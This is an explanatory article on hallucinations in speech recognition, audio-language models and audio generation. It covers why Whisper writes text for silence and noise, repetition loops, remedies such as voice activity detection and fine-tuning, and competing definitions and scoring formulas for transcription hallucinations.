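# Hallucinations in speech and audio AI: how they are classified, detected and explained

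## How audio models work and what makes an output false

A hallucination in speech and audio AI is fluent output that a system presents as a transcript or a fact, although the evidence the task depends on does not support it. In a typical case, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) report in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed a recording of a rooster as "i'm the best" and a car horn as "the train is coming up". Researchers define the term differently, and some prefer the psychiatric word confabulation, but they all study output that reads or sounds normal and that the evidence does not support.

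Such output comes from three families of system. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text, ideally the words the speaker said. A large audio-language model (LALM) takes in a recording together with a question or instruction and answers in text. The recording may contain speech, music or other sounds, such as a dog barking. The third family turns text into sound. Text-to-speech (TTS) software reads a script aloud, and other generators make sound effects or music. The families overlap. Many newer speech recognisers contain a large language model, and *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also surveys conversational systems that both take in speech and produce it.

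### From sound to words

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a convenient example because its design is public. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, by Radford, Kim and colleagues, describes how it works. The software first cuts the audio into 30-second segments and converts each one into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that gives the energy of the sound in 80 frequency bands. Each column of the grid covers 25 milliseconds, and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds. A neural network called the encoder then turns the grid into a sequence of feature vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of sound, or 1,500 per segment. Each vector also depends on the surrounding sound, because the encoder's layers combine information from across the whole segment.

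A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word: "enjoyed", in the example that *Transfer Learning from Whisper for Microscopic Intelligibility Prediction* (2024) gives, splits into "enjoy" and "ed". At each step the decoder takes the encoder's features and the tokens written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

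p(y_t | audio, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these probabilities across all positions. In the simplest procedure, the software picks the most likely token, adds it to the text and runs the decoder again, until the decoder produces an end-of-transcript marker. Other special markers give the language and the task, and one marks a segment as having no speech.

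Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". Like a text-only language model, it predicts the next piece of text from the previous ones, but it also takes the sound as input. During training they sometimes also gave it the transcript of the preceding segment, hoping it would learn to use the wider context to resolve ambiguous audio.

An LALM has nearly the same structure. An audio encoder produces features, a smaller network called an adapter converts them into a form the language model can accept, and the language model generates the answer. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds the instruction as a condition on the next-word probability for such a system: p(y_t | audio, instruction, y_<t). The language model has usually learned from a lot of text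 before it receives any audio.

Many sound generators use the same step-by-step prediction as Whisper, but their tokens represent tiny slices of sound instead of text. A separate decoder turns the finished sequence into a waveform. *UALM* (2025), a model that both interprets and generates audio, uses 50 frames for each second of sound. Each token it generates depends on the instructions and the tokens already produced. Some other speech generators use continuous values instead of discrete tokens.

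### Language prior and acoustic evidence

Two things determine each word that a recogniser writes. One is the language prior, the model's expectation of which words come next, which it has learned from training data and which is independent of the present recording. The other is the acoustic evidence, meaning what the recording itself supports. For an ideal predictor, Bayes' rule separates them:

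p(y_t | audio, y_<t) ∝ p(y_t | y_<t) × p(audio | y_t, y_<t)

The first factor on the right is the language prior, and the second measures how well the recording fits each candidate word. If someone speaks clearly, the second factor is large for one word and tiny for the rest, so it determines the output. If the recording is so faint or noisy that it fits every candidate about equally well, the second factor cancels out and the prior determines the output. The formula is an idealisation, because a real decoder computes the left-hand side directly without separating the two factors. It still explains why the text stays fluent when the recording is unclear, since fluency comes from the prior.

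A decoder outputs no text only if it gives a high probability to its no-speech or end marker, and it has to learn when to do that. Whisper's training included segments without speech, but the model did not fully learn this. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala ran Whisper large-v3, with its built-in no-speech filter on, on 800 environmental sound clips from a standard collection, and 44.25% of the clips still produced text.

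The training data shape what the prior supplies. Radford and colleagues report that early versions of Whisper tended to insert plausible but almost always wrong speaker names, because many transcripts on the internet name the speaker, and 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who that is. Brief further training on transcripts without speaker names stopped the model from inserting them.

The prior can also override the audio when the recording is clear. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) used 700 sentences of synthetic speech, each with an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper got the word wrong in 153 of them, and Qwen2-Audio, an LALM that uses Whisper's encoder, in 251. The team wrote the sentences to provoke this mistake, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often it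 happens in everyday speech.

Another experiment skipped the last layers of Whisper's 32-layer encoder and passed the partly processed features straight to the decoder. Some of the transcripts began like the recording and then departed from it while remaining grammatical. Given features from layer 26, the decoder transcribed a passage that opens "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom".

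The encoder supplies evidence from the audio, but like the decoder, it also biases the output toward what people are likely to say. When Glazer and colleagues replaced the activity of encoder components with activity from white noise, they recovered the spoken word in 130 of 153 Whisper errors.

Yan and colleagues studied the same competition between text and audio using attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each part of its input when it produces a word. For correctly grounded words, their small recogniser drew on text in its shallower layers and increasingly on audio in the deeper ones. For hallucinated words, it drew overwhelmingly on text in every layer.

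With a larger language model, a related system from Yan and colleagues made fewer errors overall but hallucinated more. As the language model grew from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the hallucination rate on clean audiobook speech rose from 8.69% to 12.76%. The absolute rates need caution because the researchers define hallucinated words as a kind of inserted word, yet report 8.69% hallucinated words and 0.74% inserted words for the smallest model. These figures cannot both be shares of the same total. The direction of the change is more useful than its size, and it fits the idea that a stronger prior helps in most places but misleads in some.

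If weak evidence causes hallucinations, poor recordings should produce more of them than good ones, and they do. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports consistently low rates for two LALMs on parliamentary speeches and rates of up to 20% on noisier telephone calls. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that, on standard benchmarks, four recent recognisers that contain language models hallucinated on fewer than 0.4% of samples in every category, and on 0.014% in English. The two studies use different criteria, so only the comparison within the first study is a fair test of the effect of recording quality.

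Some recognisers tie the text more closely to the order of the sound. A transducer works through the encoder's features one frame (a short slice of sound) at a time. At each step, it combines the current frame with the output of a prediction network, which takes in the text so far, and computes probabilities for every possible label and for a "blank". As *Recognizing long-form speech using streaming end-to-end models* (2019) explains, a blank moves the model to the next frame, while a label is added to the transcript and the model stays on the same frame. The transcript ends after the last frame. Whisper's decoder doesn't keep a position in the audio, so it can draw on any part of the segment at any step, or on hardly any of it.

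*A comparison of end-to-end models for long-form speech recognition* (2019) found that a transducer coped well with long recordings, while models with Whisper's kind of free attention generally did not. However, an ordinary transducer can emit several labels without advancing through the audio. *An Investigation of Monotonic Transducers for Large-Scale Automatic Speech Recognition* (Moritz, Seide and colleagues, 2022) describes "runaway hallucination", in which the model keeps emitting labels without advancing. Stricter variants prevent this by allowing only one output per frame. Even these variants have a prior over text, because their prediction network is still an internal language model.

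### What makes an output false

An output is false when it doesn't match what it should, and what it should match depends on the task. Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* that a transcript should be judged against the spoken content, whether or not what the speaker said is true. For LALMs, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) use groundedness in *MISHAP-Bench*, meaning that the relevant evidence supports every claim in a response. They distinguish context hallucinations, which the recording does not support, from knowledge hallucinations, which outside facts do not support. Generated sound has to match its instructions.

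| Task | Evidence that decides | Example of a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | The words spoken | "Thank you" for the noise of a jackhammer |
| Describing a recording | The sounds present | Two cat meows in a clip of background noise |
| Stating a fact about the world | Outside facts | An award that the song in the recording never won |
| Generating sound | The instructions, including any script | A spoken sentence that is not in the script |

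The table reflects a general distinction from research on text. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "faithfulness" for agreement with the input and the instructions, and "factuality" for agreement with the real world. An output can have one without the other. If a speaker says that Alberta is a US state, a transcript with that sentence is faithful but factually false, and it is the right transcript. A transcript that changes "Alberta" to "Alaska" is factually true but unfaithful. A true sentence that a recogniser adds at the end of a recording is also unfaithful, and it counts as a hallucination because nobody said it.

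*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for text models, separates hallucination from factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains why: judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging hallucination only requires comparing the response with the evidence the model was supposed to use. This distinction works well for transcripts but less well for LALMs, because if a user asks about a song's awards, the relevant evidence is outside facts, and the answer can't be checked against the recording.

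*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter sense of faithfulness, in which a response must reflect the auditory evidence that the model actually used. For example, a model might correctly answer "a dog" only because the question mentions a park. The answer is not a hallucination, because the recording supports it, but it is not faithful in this sense.

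### One recording, four errors

The usual measure of a transcript is word error rate (WER). One aligns the output with a correct reference transcript, counts the fewest word changes that turn one into the other, and divides by the length of the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. Koudounas and colleagues give the five-word reference "They are playing chess outside". A recogniser that adds "with magical stones" has inserted three words, so its WER is 3/5, or 0.60. WER can exceed 1 if there are enough insertions.

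WER does not reflect the kind of error or how much it matters. Suppose a nurse says another five-word sentence, "Do not take pills today", and four recognisers each make one mistake.

| Output | What went wrong | Change | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take pill today | Ordinary error: the right word with the wrong ending | 1 substitution | 0.20 |
| Do not take bills today | Mishearing: a different word that sounds like "pills" | 1 substitution | 0.20 |
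| Do not take sleeping pills today | Hallucination: nothing in the recording corresponds to "sleeping" | 1 insertion | 0.20 |
| Do take pills today | Omission: "not" is missing | 1 deletion | 0.20 |

The first error is trivial. The hallucination narrows the warning to one kind of pill. The omission reverses the warning, even though the nurse spoke every word that remains. Xu and colleagues count omissions as hallucinations when the task calls for a complete account of the input, while Yan and colleagues count only inserted words. An omission adds nothing unsupported, so it is better treated as a separate failure, but this one is the most dangerous of the four errors.

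WER also penalises harmless differences, such as "you're" for "you are". Radford and colleagues standardised spelling and format before scoring, which lowered WER by up to 50 percent on some datasets. WER is undefined for a recording with no speech, because it divides by N, the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala therefore count any text produced from such a recording as a hallucination, and report the share of clips that produce text.

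## Transcripts of words nobody said

When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, but Whisper rarely produces one. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran the large-v3 version on 1,810 clips without speech. It wrote words for 61.9% of the clips of room noise, 97.0% of the music clips (some of which may contain singing) and 89.9% of the clips of other sounds. The remaining transcripts had no words but still contained something, such as a full stop.

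### Why silence produces text

When a segment contains only silence or noise, the model's language prior determines which word ranks highest. The transcript stays empty only if the end-of-transcript marker outranks that word at the first step.

*The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) examined non-speech clips for which Whisper had produced text. At the first position, it compared the no-speech marker with the best text token by their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The marker trailed by 4.6 to 8.0 points, depending on the size of the model. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so these gaps make the text token roughly 100 to 3,000 times as likely as the marker.

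The marker's score does respond to the audio: it was generally higher for non-speech than for speech, but still too low for the model to choose the marker. When the team added 5 points to the score in Whisper small, the share of non-speech clips with text fell from 96.2% to 24.3%, but 7.4% of the clips with real speech had empty transcripts. Much of the failure therefore comes from how the model weighs writing against stopping. The experiments do not establish why training produced this balance.

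After the first word, ordinary prediction continues: once the decoder has written "thanks", "for watching" is a likely continuation.

If this account is right, recognisers without such a decoder should produce text from non-speech audio less often, and most of them do. Borodin and colleagues ran 15 recognisers on 630 clips of silence, noise and music. The eight with Whisper's kind of decoder produced text for 74% to almost 100% of the clips. The two transducers did so for 1.9% and 24.8%. The other five use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which labels each short frame of sound separately, without using the text so far. Four of these produced text for 11% to 36% of the clips, but the fifth did for 61%. The CTC and transducer models usually produced short fragments, not sentences.

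### Stock phrases and web video

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, collected 301,317 audio files without speech. Most came from AudioSet, a collection of labelled YouTube clips, and the team added other sound libraries, artificial noise and pure silence. They removed files whose labels suggested a human voice, and all music, because the labels did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. They ran Whisper large-v3 with the language set to English and without random sampling, and counted every output that contained a letter or a number.

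Whisper produced such text for 121,378 files, or 40.3%. It generated 41,231 different outputs, but the 1,270 that occurred more than once made up 67% of all hallucinations. Two phrases accounted for about 35%.

| Output | Share of hallucinations | On the team's removal list |
|---|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% | No |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% | Yes |
| so | 3.80% | No |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% | Yes |
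| the | 2.50% | No |
| i m not sure what i m doing here | 0.54% | Yes |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.46% | Yes |

The wording suggests that the prior came from video transcripts. People say "thanks for watching" at the end of a video, and Amara is a platform for subtitling videos. Barański and colleagues conclude that training on such transcripts is a strong factor. Zolkepli reports that Whisper also produces the Malay for "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued". This evidence is indirect, since neither study traced a phrase to particular training files. It is strong for subtitle credits, which hardly anyone speaks aloud, and weak for "so" and "the", which are common in any English text. The speaker names that early versions of Whisper invented are a similar case.

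The type of sound had little influence on the hallucination rate. In a subset of 8,272 ten-second clips, the rate ranged from 31.4% for background sounds to 48.9% for sounds with an ambiguous source. Length mattered more: when the team cut or repeated 200 sounds to fixed lengths, the rate was 52.1% at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. Changing the length usually changed the text too, so the sound alone does not determine the phrase, except in some cases, such as animal noises transcribed as "meow" or "woof".

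The team used these outputs to build a "bag of hallucinations", a list of phrases to delete from finished transcripts. A phrase qualified if it had appeared more than four times and a separate language model rated it as improbable in ordinary English. The second condition keeps "thank you" off the list, because deleting it everywhere would remove real thanks, but this means the list misses the most common hallucination.

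The 40.3% is one of several very different rates reported for Whisper large-v3. The table gives the rates from four teams.

| Study | Audio | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 mixed non-speech files | Any letter or number | 40.3% |
| Borodin and colleagues | 630 clips of silence, noise and music | Any letter, after removing tags such as "[music]" | 77.0% |
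| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,732 clips of city sounds | Any text left after Whisper's no-speech filter | 76.08% |
| Calm-Whisper | The same 8,732 clips | Any output at all | 99.97% |

The last two rows differ by 24 points even though they use the same model and clips. A hallucination rate on non-speech audio is hard to interpret without the counting rule, the decoder settings and the length of the clips.

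### How a loop sustains itself

Silence and noise tend to cause different failures. Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other audio before them, after them or on both sides. When they added silence, 67.5% of the detected hallucinations contained a phrase from the bag and 34.1% contained looping. When they added noise, 21.6% contained a phrase from the bag and 80.3% contained looping.

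Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, give an example of looping from ordinary read speech. A speaker with an Indian accent read "boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers", and Whisper large-v3 transcribed this as "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of".

A loop sustains itself through the text that the decoder has already written. In ordinary text, a phrase that has just occurred twice in a row is more likely than usual to occur again, so every copy raises the probability of another. Clear speech ends the loop because the audio doesn't match the next copy, but noise and silence provide little evidence against it. If the software always picks the most likely token, it keeps making the same choice in nearly the same context and may continue until it reaches its length limit. Whisper can also pass the text of one 30-second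 segment to the next as context, so a loop can continue into new audio.

Experiments support the view that loops arise in the decoder. Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of each recording in a collection of about 26,000 spoken sentences. Whisper small then inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops. For wav2vec2, a CTC recogniser with no language model, under 2% of the inserted words were in loops. But a language model in the decoder does not always cause looping. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which is built on a large language model, inserted only 1,353 words, 3% of them in loops. For two Granite-Speech models of the same general type, 49% to 57% of the inserted words were in loops. The team attributes the difference to how strongly each system compresses the audio before it reaches the language model. That is plausible, but the systems also differ in their training data.

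To find the components involved, Glazer and colleagues collected 102 utterances on which Whisper tended to loop and altered parts of its decoder one at a time. The most influential parts belonged to cross-attention, the mechanism the decoder uses to draw on the encoder's features. Intervening on a single attention head, one of the parallel units in such a mechanism, reduced repetition by 78.1%. This fits the explanation above, since cross-attention is where information from the recording could keep the decoder from repeating itself again.

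The prior can also cause the opposite error, in which the model leaves out repetitions that were spoken. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers joined copies of a short recording, so they knew how often the phrase occurred. With four or eight copies, Whisper large-v3 transcribed about a quarter of them, and with 16 or 32 it returned no transcript. A CTC recogniser transcribed the correct number. A program that simply deletes repeated phrases would make this error worse, because people do repeat themselves.

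*CAST* (2026) describes a captioning system for entertainment television that repairs loops more carefully. Its detector ignores phrases that occur fewer than six times in a row, so it doesn't flag a character who says "no no no". When it finds a loop, the system first transcribes the passage again with some randomness in the choice of tokens, which often breaks the cycle. If that fails, it looks for the point where the loop began and splits the audio there. The detector flagged 55 of 9,001 segments, or about one for every hour of audio.

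### Calm-Whisper and the attention heads

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) tried to find the parts of Whisper large-v3 that produce text from noise. They studied self-attention, which the decoder uses to draw on the text it has already written. Each decoder layer has 20 self-attention heads, numbered 0 to 19. The team switched off the heads with the same number in every layer, one number at a time, and ran the model on the 8,732 city sounds. The unaltered model had produced output for 99.97% of these clips.

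Switching off head 1 lowered the hallucination rate by more than 30%. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered it to 24.10%. This drop is the basis for the paper's statement that 3 of 20 heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations. But the word error rate on clean audiobook speech rose from 2.12% to 3.57%.

The team then kept all the heads and fine-tuned only those three on 105 hours of noise paired with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, the hallucination rate was 15.51% and WER was 2.19%. Outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. When the team trained the whole decoder on the same noise instead, the hallucination rate fell to 0.01% but WER rose to 100%, which made the model useless for speech.

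The reduction is large, but the evidence that a few heads are responsible is weaker than it looks from "3 of 20". Each of the three numbers refers to one head in each of the decoder's 32 layers, so the training changed 96 heads. The effects also do not simply add up, since switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than switching off head 1 alone. The paper reports that switching off any of the other 12 numbers increased the rate, but the rate was already 99.97%, so only about three clips were left that could add to it. The team also selected the heads on the same city sounds that it used for the final test.

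Later work supports the same conclusion. Borodin and colleagues applied the head-screening method to two other recognisers with similar decoders. Switching off the selected heads lowered the hallucination rate from 77.5% to 72.9% in Canary-1B and had no effect in OWSM. They also trained randomly chosen parameters of Whisper. Afterwards, every size of the model produced text for at most 2% of non-speech clips, although the damage to speech recognition varied a lot. Zolkepli found that further training of the attention components alone barely reduced Whisper's hallucinations, while also training the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, helped in all 15 comparisons. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reduces hallucinations by changing the encoder's output before decoding starts. Since changes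 to many different parts of a model can reduce hallucinations, success in changing one part is not good evidence that they originate there.

### What the remedies act on

Voice activity detection (VAD) uses separate software to find the stretches of audio that contain speech and discard the rest before the recogniser receives it. Barański and colleagues tested it on speech with noise attached, where Whisper's insertions had pushed WER to 104.8%. SileroVAD reduced WER to 8.0%, but WebRTC only reduced it to 68.3%. Deleting loops and phrases from the bag gave 17.1%, and combining this with SileroVAD gave 6.5%. The deletion method also scores zero for remaining hallucinations, but WER is the fairer comparison because the team's hallucination detector checks for exactly the loops and phrases that the method deletes.

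VAD fails when it mistakes noise for speech. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61% for SileroVAD on a standard set of environmental sounds, so many noises could still reach the recogniser. The results also depend on what the software does with the gaps it finds. When Borodin and colleagues tested Whisper turbo on 40 long recordings, it wrote 62.0 words per minute of gap without VAD. Muting the gaps but leaving them in place increased this to 81.2, because silence also triggers text. Extracting the stretches of speech and transcribing each one separately reduced it to 4.7, and WER fell from 7.4% to 4.5%.

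The Whisper decoder that writes the text also estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech. If this probability exceeds the silence threshold, normally 0.6, the software discards the text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala varied the threshold for Whisper medium. At 0.6, 29.49% of non-speech clips still produced text, and the filter rejected 0.14% of speech clips. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduced the first figure to 13.08% but raised the second to 0.80%. The speech came from audiobooks, so the filter could reject more speech when voices are faint or noisy. For large-v3, lowering the threshold to 0.5 hardly helped, and 45.99% of non-speech clips still produced text.

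If the decoder starts each segment without the transcript of the previous one, a loop or stock phrase cannot spread from one segment to the next, though it can still occur within a segment. The decoder also loses the wider context meant to help it with ambiguous audio.

According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a program for running models on servers, lacks two of these settings, the no-speech threshold and the option to drop previous text.

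Phrase lists act on the finished transcript and work only for phrases someone has already collected. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a list from one set of sounds and applied it to the city sounds, the hallucination rate fell only from 76.08% to 75.41%. A match with the list also doesn't show whether a phrase was invented or spoken. In Zolkepli's tests of large-v3, more than half of the outputs on clips that a VAD had confirmed as free of speech exactly matched a known hallucination, but so did about a fifth of the outputs on clips with speech. A list is much safer to use once other software has established that nobody is speaking.

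Fine-tuning on noise paired with empty transcripts changes the model itself, so it works with any serving software, but the model may learn to write less in general. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper turbo whose training included non-speech audio. It wrote words for 16.7% of the room-noise clips, compared with 59.5% for the original model. But when synthetic voices spoke common hallucination phrases, it recovered 41.1% of them, compared with 68.0% for the original. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech.

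Borodin and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained only the parameters that produce the end marker's score. The share of non-speech clips for which Whisper small produced text fell from 91.7% to 3.3%. But the altered model also returned nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 38.7% of accented ones and 42.7% of those with heavy noise, so a test on clean audiobooks alone would have missed most of that loss.

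Zolkepli's solution is to train on both noise and spoken phrases, to teach the model to leave out "thank you for watching" over noise but transcribe it when a voice says it. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included the spoken phrases. The model trained with the phrases wrote words for fewer voice-free clips in 31 pairs and recovered more spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for only one of the 42 room-noise clips (2.4%), but it did so for 47.8% of a larger set of real voice-free recordings. It also made more errors than the original model across 58 languages.

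### From noise clips to ordinary speech

Researchers use non-speech audio because every word in the transcript must then be invented, so no one has to decide whether it was a mishearing. *HALAS* (2026), a dataset of hallucinations that people labelled in recordings of business calls, notes that earlier teams had tested their remedies only on non-speech or artificially corrupted speech. Those tests leave out words that a recogniser adds in the middle of a real sentence. A voice activity detector (VAD) does little to prevent these additions, because it correctly lets the sentence through.

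The results do apply to pauses and to the noise around speech, and hallucinations become much more common as the noise gets longer. Barański and colleagues attached noise to 80 recordings without overlapping the speech. The rate of detected hallucinations was 0.3% with one second of noise, 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with thirty. Long pauses are therefore a risk even in good recordings, which matters for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often makes pauses longer.

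How often this happens in use depends on how much speech-free audio reaches the recogniser. Zolkepli searched several collections for long loops and for words where a VAD found no speech. These turned up in 54.70% of clips in AudioSet, 2.94% in recordings of meetings, 0.41% in a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos, and 0.01% in curated read speech. The podcast and YouTube figure is low partly because the clips had already been trimmed to the speech. It could be much higher if the pauses and music were left in. None of these figures includes invented words within speech, which the search could not detect.

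### Recognisers released in 2026

Newer systems make fewer errors on speech, but they can still produce words when nobody is speaking. Cohere's Transcribe model, released in March 2026, took first place on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking by WER, with an average of 5.42% against 7.44% for Whisper large-v3. But Cohere describes the model as "eager to transcribe, even non-speech sounds", and says that most speech models with the same kind of decoder share the problem.

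Qwen3-ASR, also from 2026, handles pauses better. Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence into speech recordings, up to three quarters of each utterance's length. The Qwen3 models' WER hardly changed, while Whisper's and Granite-Speech's rose almost in proportion to the silence. Fewer than 4% of the words the Qwen3 models inserted belonged to loops, compared with 57% to 60% for Whisper small. Every recording in this test contained speech, so it does not show how the Qwen3 models handle files without any.

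OpenAI also reports that its transcription model from December 2025 produces 89% fewer hallucinations than whisper-1, the version of Whisper in its API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API*. This relative reduction does not show how many silent recordings still produce text. If whisper-1 produced text for nearly every silent clip, the new model would still do so for about one in ten.

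The older model, Whisper large-v3, also remains in wide use. Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million downloads a month in 2026, against 568,000 for its nearest open rival. Developers also train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, after filtering out the hallucinated ones. Zolkepli argues that this hides the problem without fixing it, because the training data then contains almost no examples in which the right answer is an empty transcript. The argument is reasonable, but Zolkepli tested only versions of Whisper, not the recognisers trained on its transcripts.

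## Mishearings and the boundary with invented text

When a recording contains speech, a wrong word in the output may be a distortion of what the speaker said, and researchers have to decide which errors count as distortions and which as inventions. "White rice" for the spoken "white lice" is clearly a mishearing, while "thank you" for "oh my god" is clearly an invention. Many errors fall between these, and published definitions classify them differently.

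### Four definitions and six errors

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, define a hallucination as a transcript that is "semantically unrelated to the source utterance, yet still fluent and coherent". They judge the transcript as a whole by comparing its meaning with the reference transcript's. The paper's introduction is stricter, requiring that the output have neither a phonetic nor a semantic connection to the speech. By this definition, a sentence with an unrelated meaning is not a hallucination if it sounds like what the speaker said.

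*HALAS*, the dataset of business calls, used a third rule. Its annotators marked any output, or any fragment of one, that had "no phonetic correspondence" with the audio, even if it was a single word and regardless of its meaning or fluency. They compared the output with the recording, not with a reference transcript.

Koudounas and colleagues define a hallucination narrowly, as fluent text "completely unrelated" to the sound. But in practice their benchmark, SHALLOW, counts almost any difference from the reference transcript as a hallucination, including sound-alike words and wrong grammatical endings. It divides hallucinations into lexical, phonetic, morphological and semantic types.

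The table applies each definition to six errors from their paper. Whisper large-v3 produced the first two and Phi-4, a recogniser built on a language model, produced the last three. The chess sentence is synthetic.

| Speaker's words | Transcript | Unrelated meaning | Unrelated meaning and sound | No matching sound (HALAS) | SHALLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o my god | thank you | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
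| alice give up boxing | and skip that book scene | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| They are playing chess outside | They are playing chess outside with magical stones | No | No | Yes, the last three words | Yes |
| i feel like the room is spinning | i feel like the room is empty | No | No | Yes, "empty" | Yes |
| is my cut infected or just healing | is my cat infected or just healing | No | No | No | Yes |
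| i can not rotate my neck | i can rotate my neck | No | No | No | Yes |

Only "thank you" is a hallucination under all four definitions. "Skip that book scene" has nothing to do with boxing, but it sounds enough like "give up boxing" to be a mishearing. Neither definition from Frieske and Shi covers the magical stones, because both apply to the whole transcript, which is mostly correct.

If a hallucination is output that the evidence does not support, the HALAS rule comes closest to that definition. It compares the words with the recording and can pick out a single fragment. It also does not count the missing "not" as a hallucination, because that is an omission.

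The rule does not specify how much resemblance is enough. *OWLS* (2025) describes a test in which researchers set recognisers of different sizes to treat Afrikaans speech as English. One sentence began "Vir daardie rede, als wat jy op die TV sien". A model with 0.5 billion parameters transcribed this as "For Dore the Rieda also got the optic fissure", which follows the sound almost syllable by syllable. The largest model, with 18 billion, produced "For the ordinary, the oasis varies between the oasis and the oasis", which begins like the recording and then departs from it, with no obvious word at which mishearing turns into invention. Such cases may be rare in ordinary English speech, since pairs of HALAS annotators working independently agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

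### How SHALLOW calculates its scores

SHALLOW compares a transcript with a reference and gives four separate scores, with higher values for worse transcripts. The lexical fabrication score is a weighted count of word errors:

LF = 0.5 r_i + 0.3 r_s + 0.2 r_d

Here r_i is the share of the transcript's words that are insertions, while r_s and r_d are the shares of the reference's words that the recogniser substituted and deleted, respectively. Insertions have the largest weight because they usually have the least basis in the audio. LF is 1 if every word in the transcript is an insertion, unless the words are fillers such as "uhm". In the chess example, three of the transcript's eight words are insertions, so LF is 0.5 × 3/8, or about 0.19.

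For the phonetic fabrication score, the software converts both texts into codes for their approximate pronunciation, using an algorithm called Metaphone. It then averages three measures of how much the codes differ:

PF = (H + L + (1 − JW)) / 3

H is the Hamming distance, the share of positions at which the two codes differ. L is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one code into the other, divided by the length of the longer code. JW is the Jaro-Winkler similarity, which is high when the codes share characters and begin alike. A good sound-alike gets a low score, despite the name "phonetic fabrication".

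The Hamming distance makes PF sensitive to where an error falls. "I bent to the retirement party" for "I went to the retirement party" scores only 0.04, but "I leaned the kitchen" for "I cleaned the kitchen" scores 0.31 because the missing sound near the start shifts every later character by one position.

The morphological score combines sentence structure with grammar, spelling and punctuation:

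GE = (0.4 E_gr + 0.3 E_sp + 0.3 E_pu) / N

ME = 0.4 SD + 0.6 GE

The three E terms are the numbers of grammar, spelling and punctuation errors in the transcript, and N is the number of words. SD, the structural divergence, is the share of grammatical relations (such as a particular noun being the subject of a particular verb) that the two sentences do not have in common.

The semantic score has a local and a global part. The local part compares short stretches of text:

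LS = 0.5 (1 − C₁) + 0.3 (1 − C₂) + 0.2 (1 − C₃)

C₁, C₂ and C₃ measure how closely stretches of one, two and three words match the most similar stretches in the reference. The global part compares whole sentences, and the paper prints it as:

GS = ((1 − SDist) + (1 − SC)) / 2

SDist is the semantic distance, which is 0 for sentences with the same meaning. SC is the semantic coherence, a text-similarity score multiplied by 1 if the transcript follows from the reference, 0.5 if it is neutral towards the reference and 0 if it contradicts the reference. Another model makes this classification. The final score is SE = 0.25 LS + 0.75 GS.

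The printed formula for GS cannot be right. A perfect transcript has SDist = 0 and SC = 1, so its global error would be 0.5, and a larger distance in meaning would lower the error. Replacing (1 − SDist) with SDist fixes both problems. Koudounas and colleagues publish the component values for three sentence pairs, so readers can recalculate SE with either version of the formula.

| Reference and transcript | SE reported | SE from the printed formula | SE with the sign corrected |
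|---|---|---|---|
| The big house is old / The small house is new | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| He played video games / He fought sports | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| I picked a red flower / I picked a dead flower | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The corrected formula reproduces the published scores for the first two pairs to within rounding, and comes closer than the printed formula on the third. The published scores therefore probably come from the correct formula, and the error is in the printed version.

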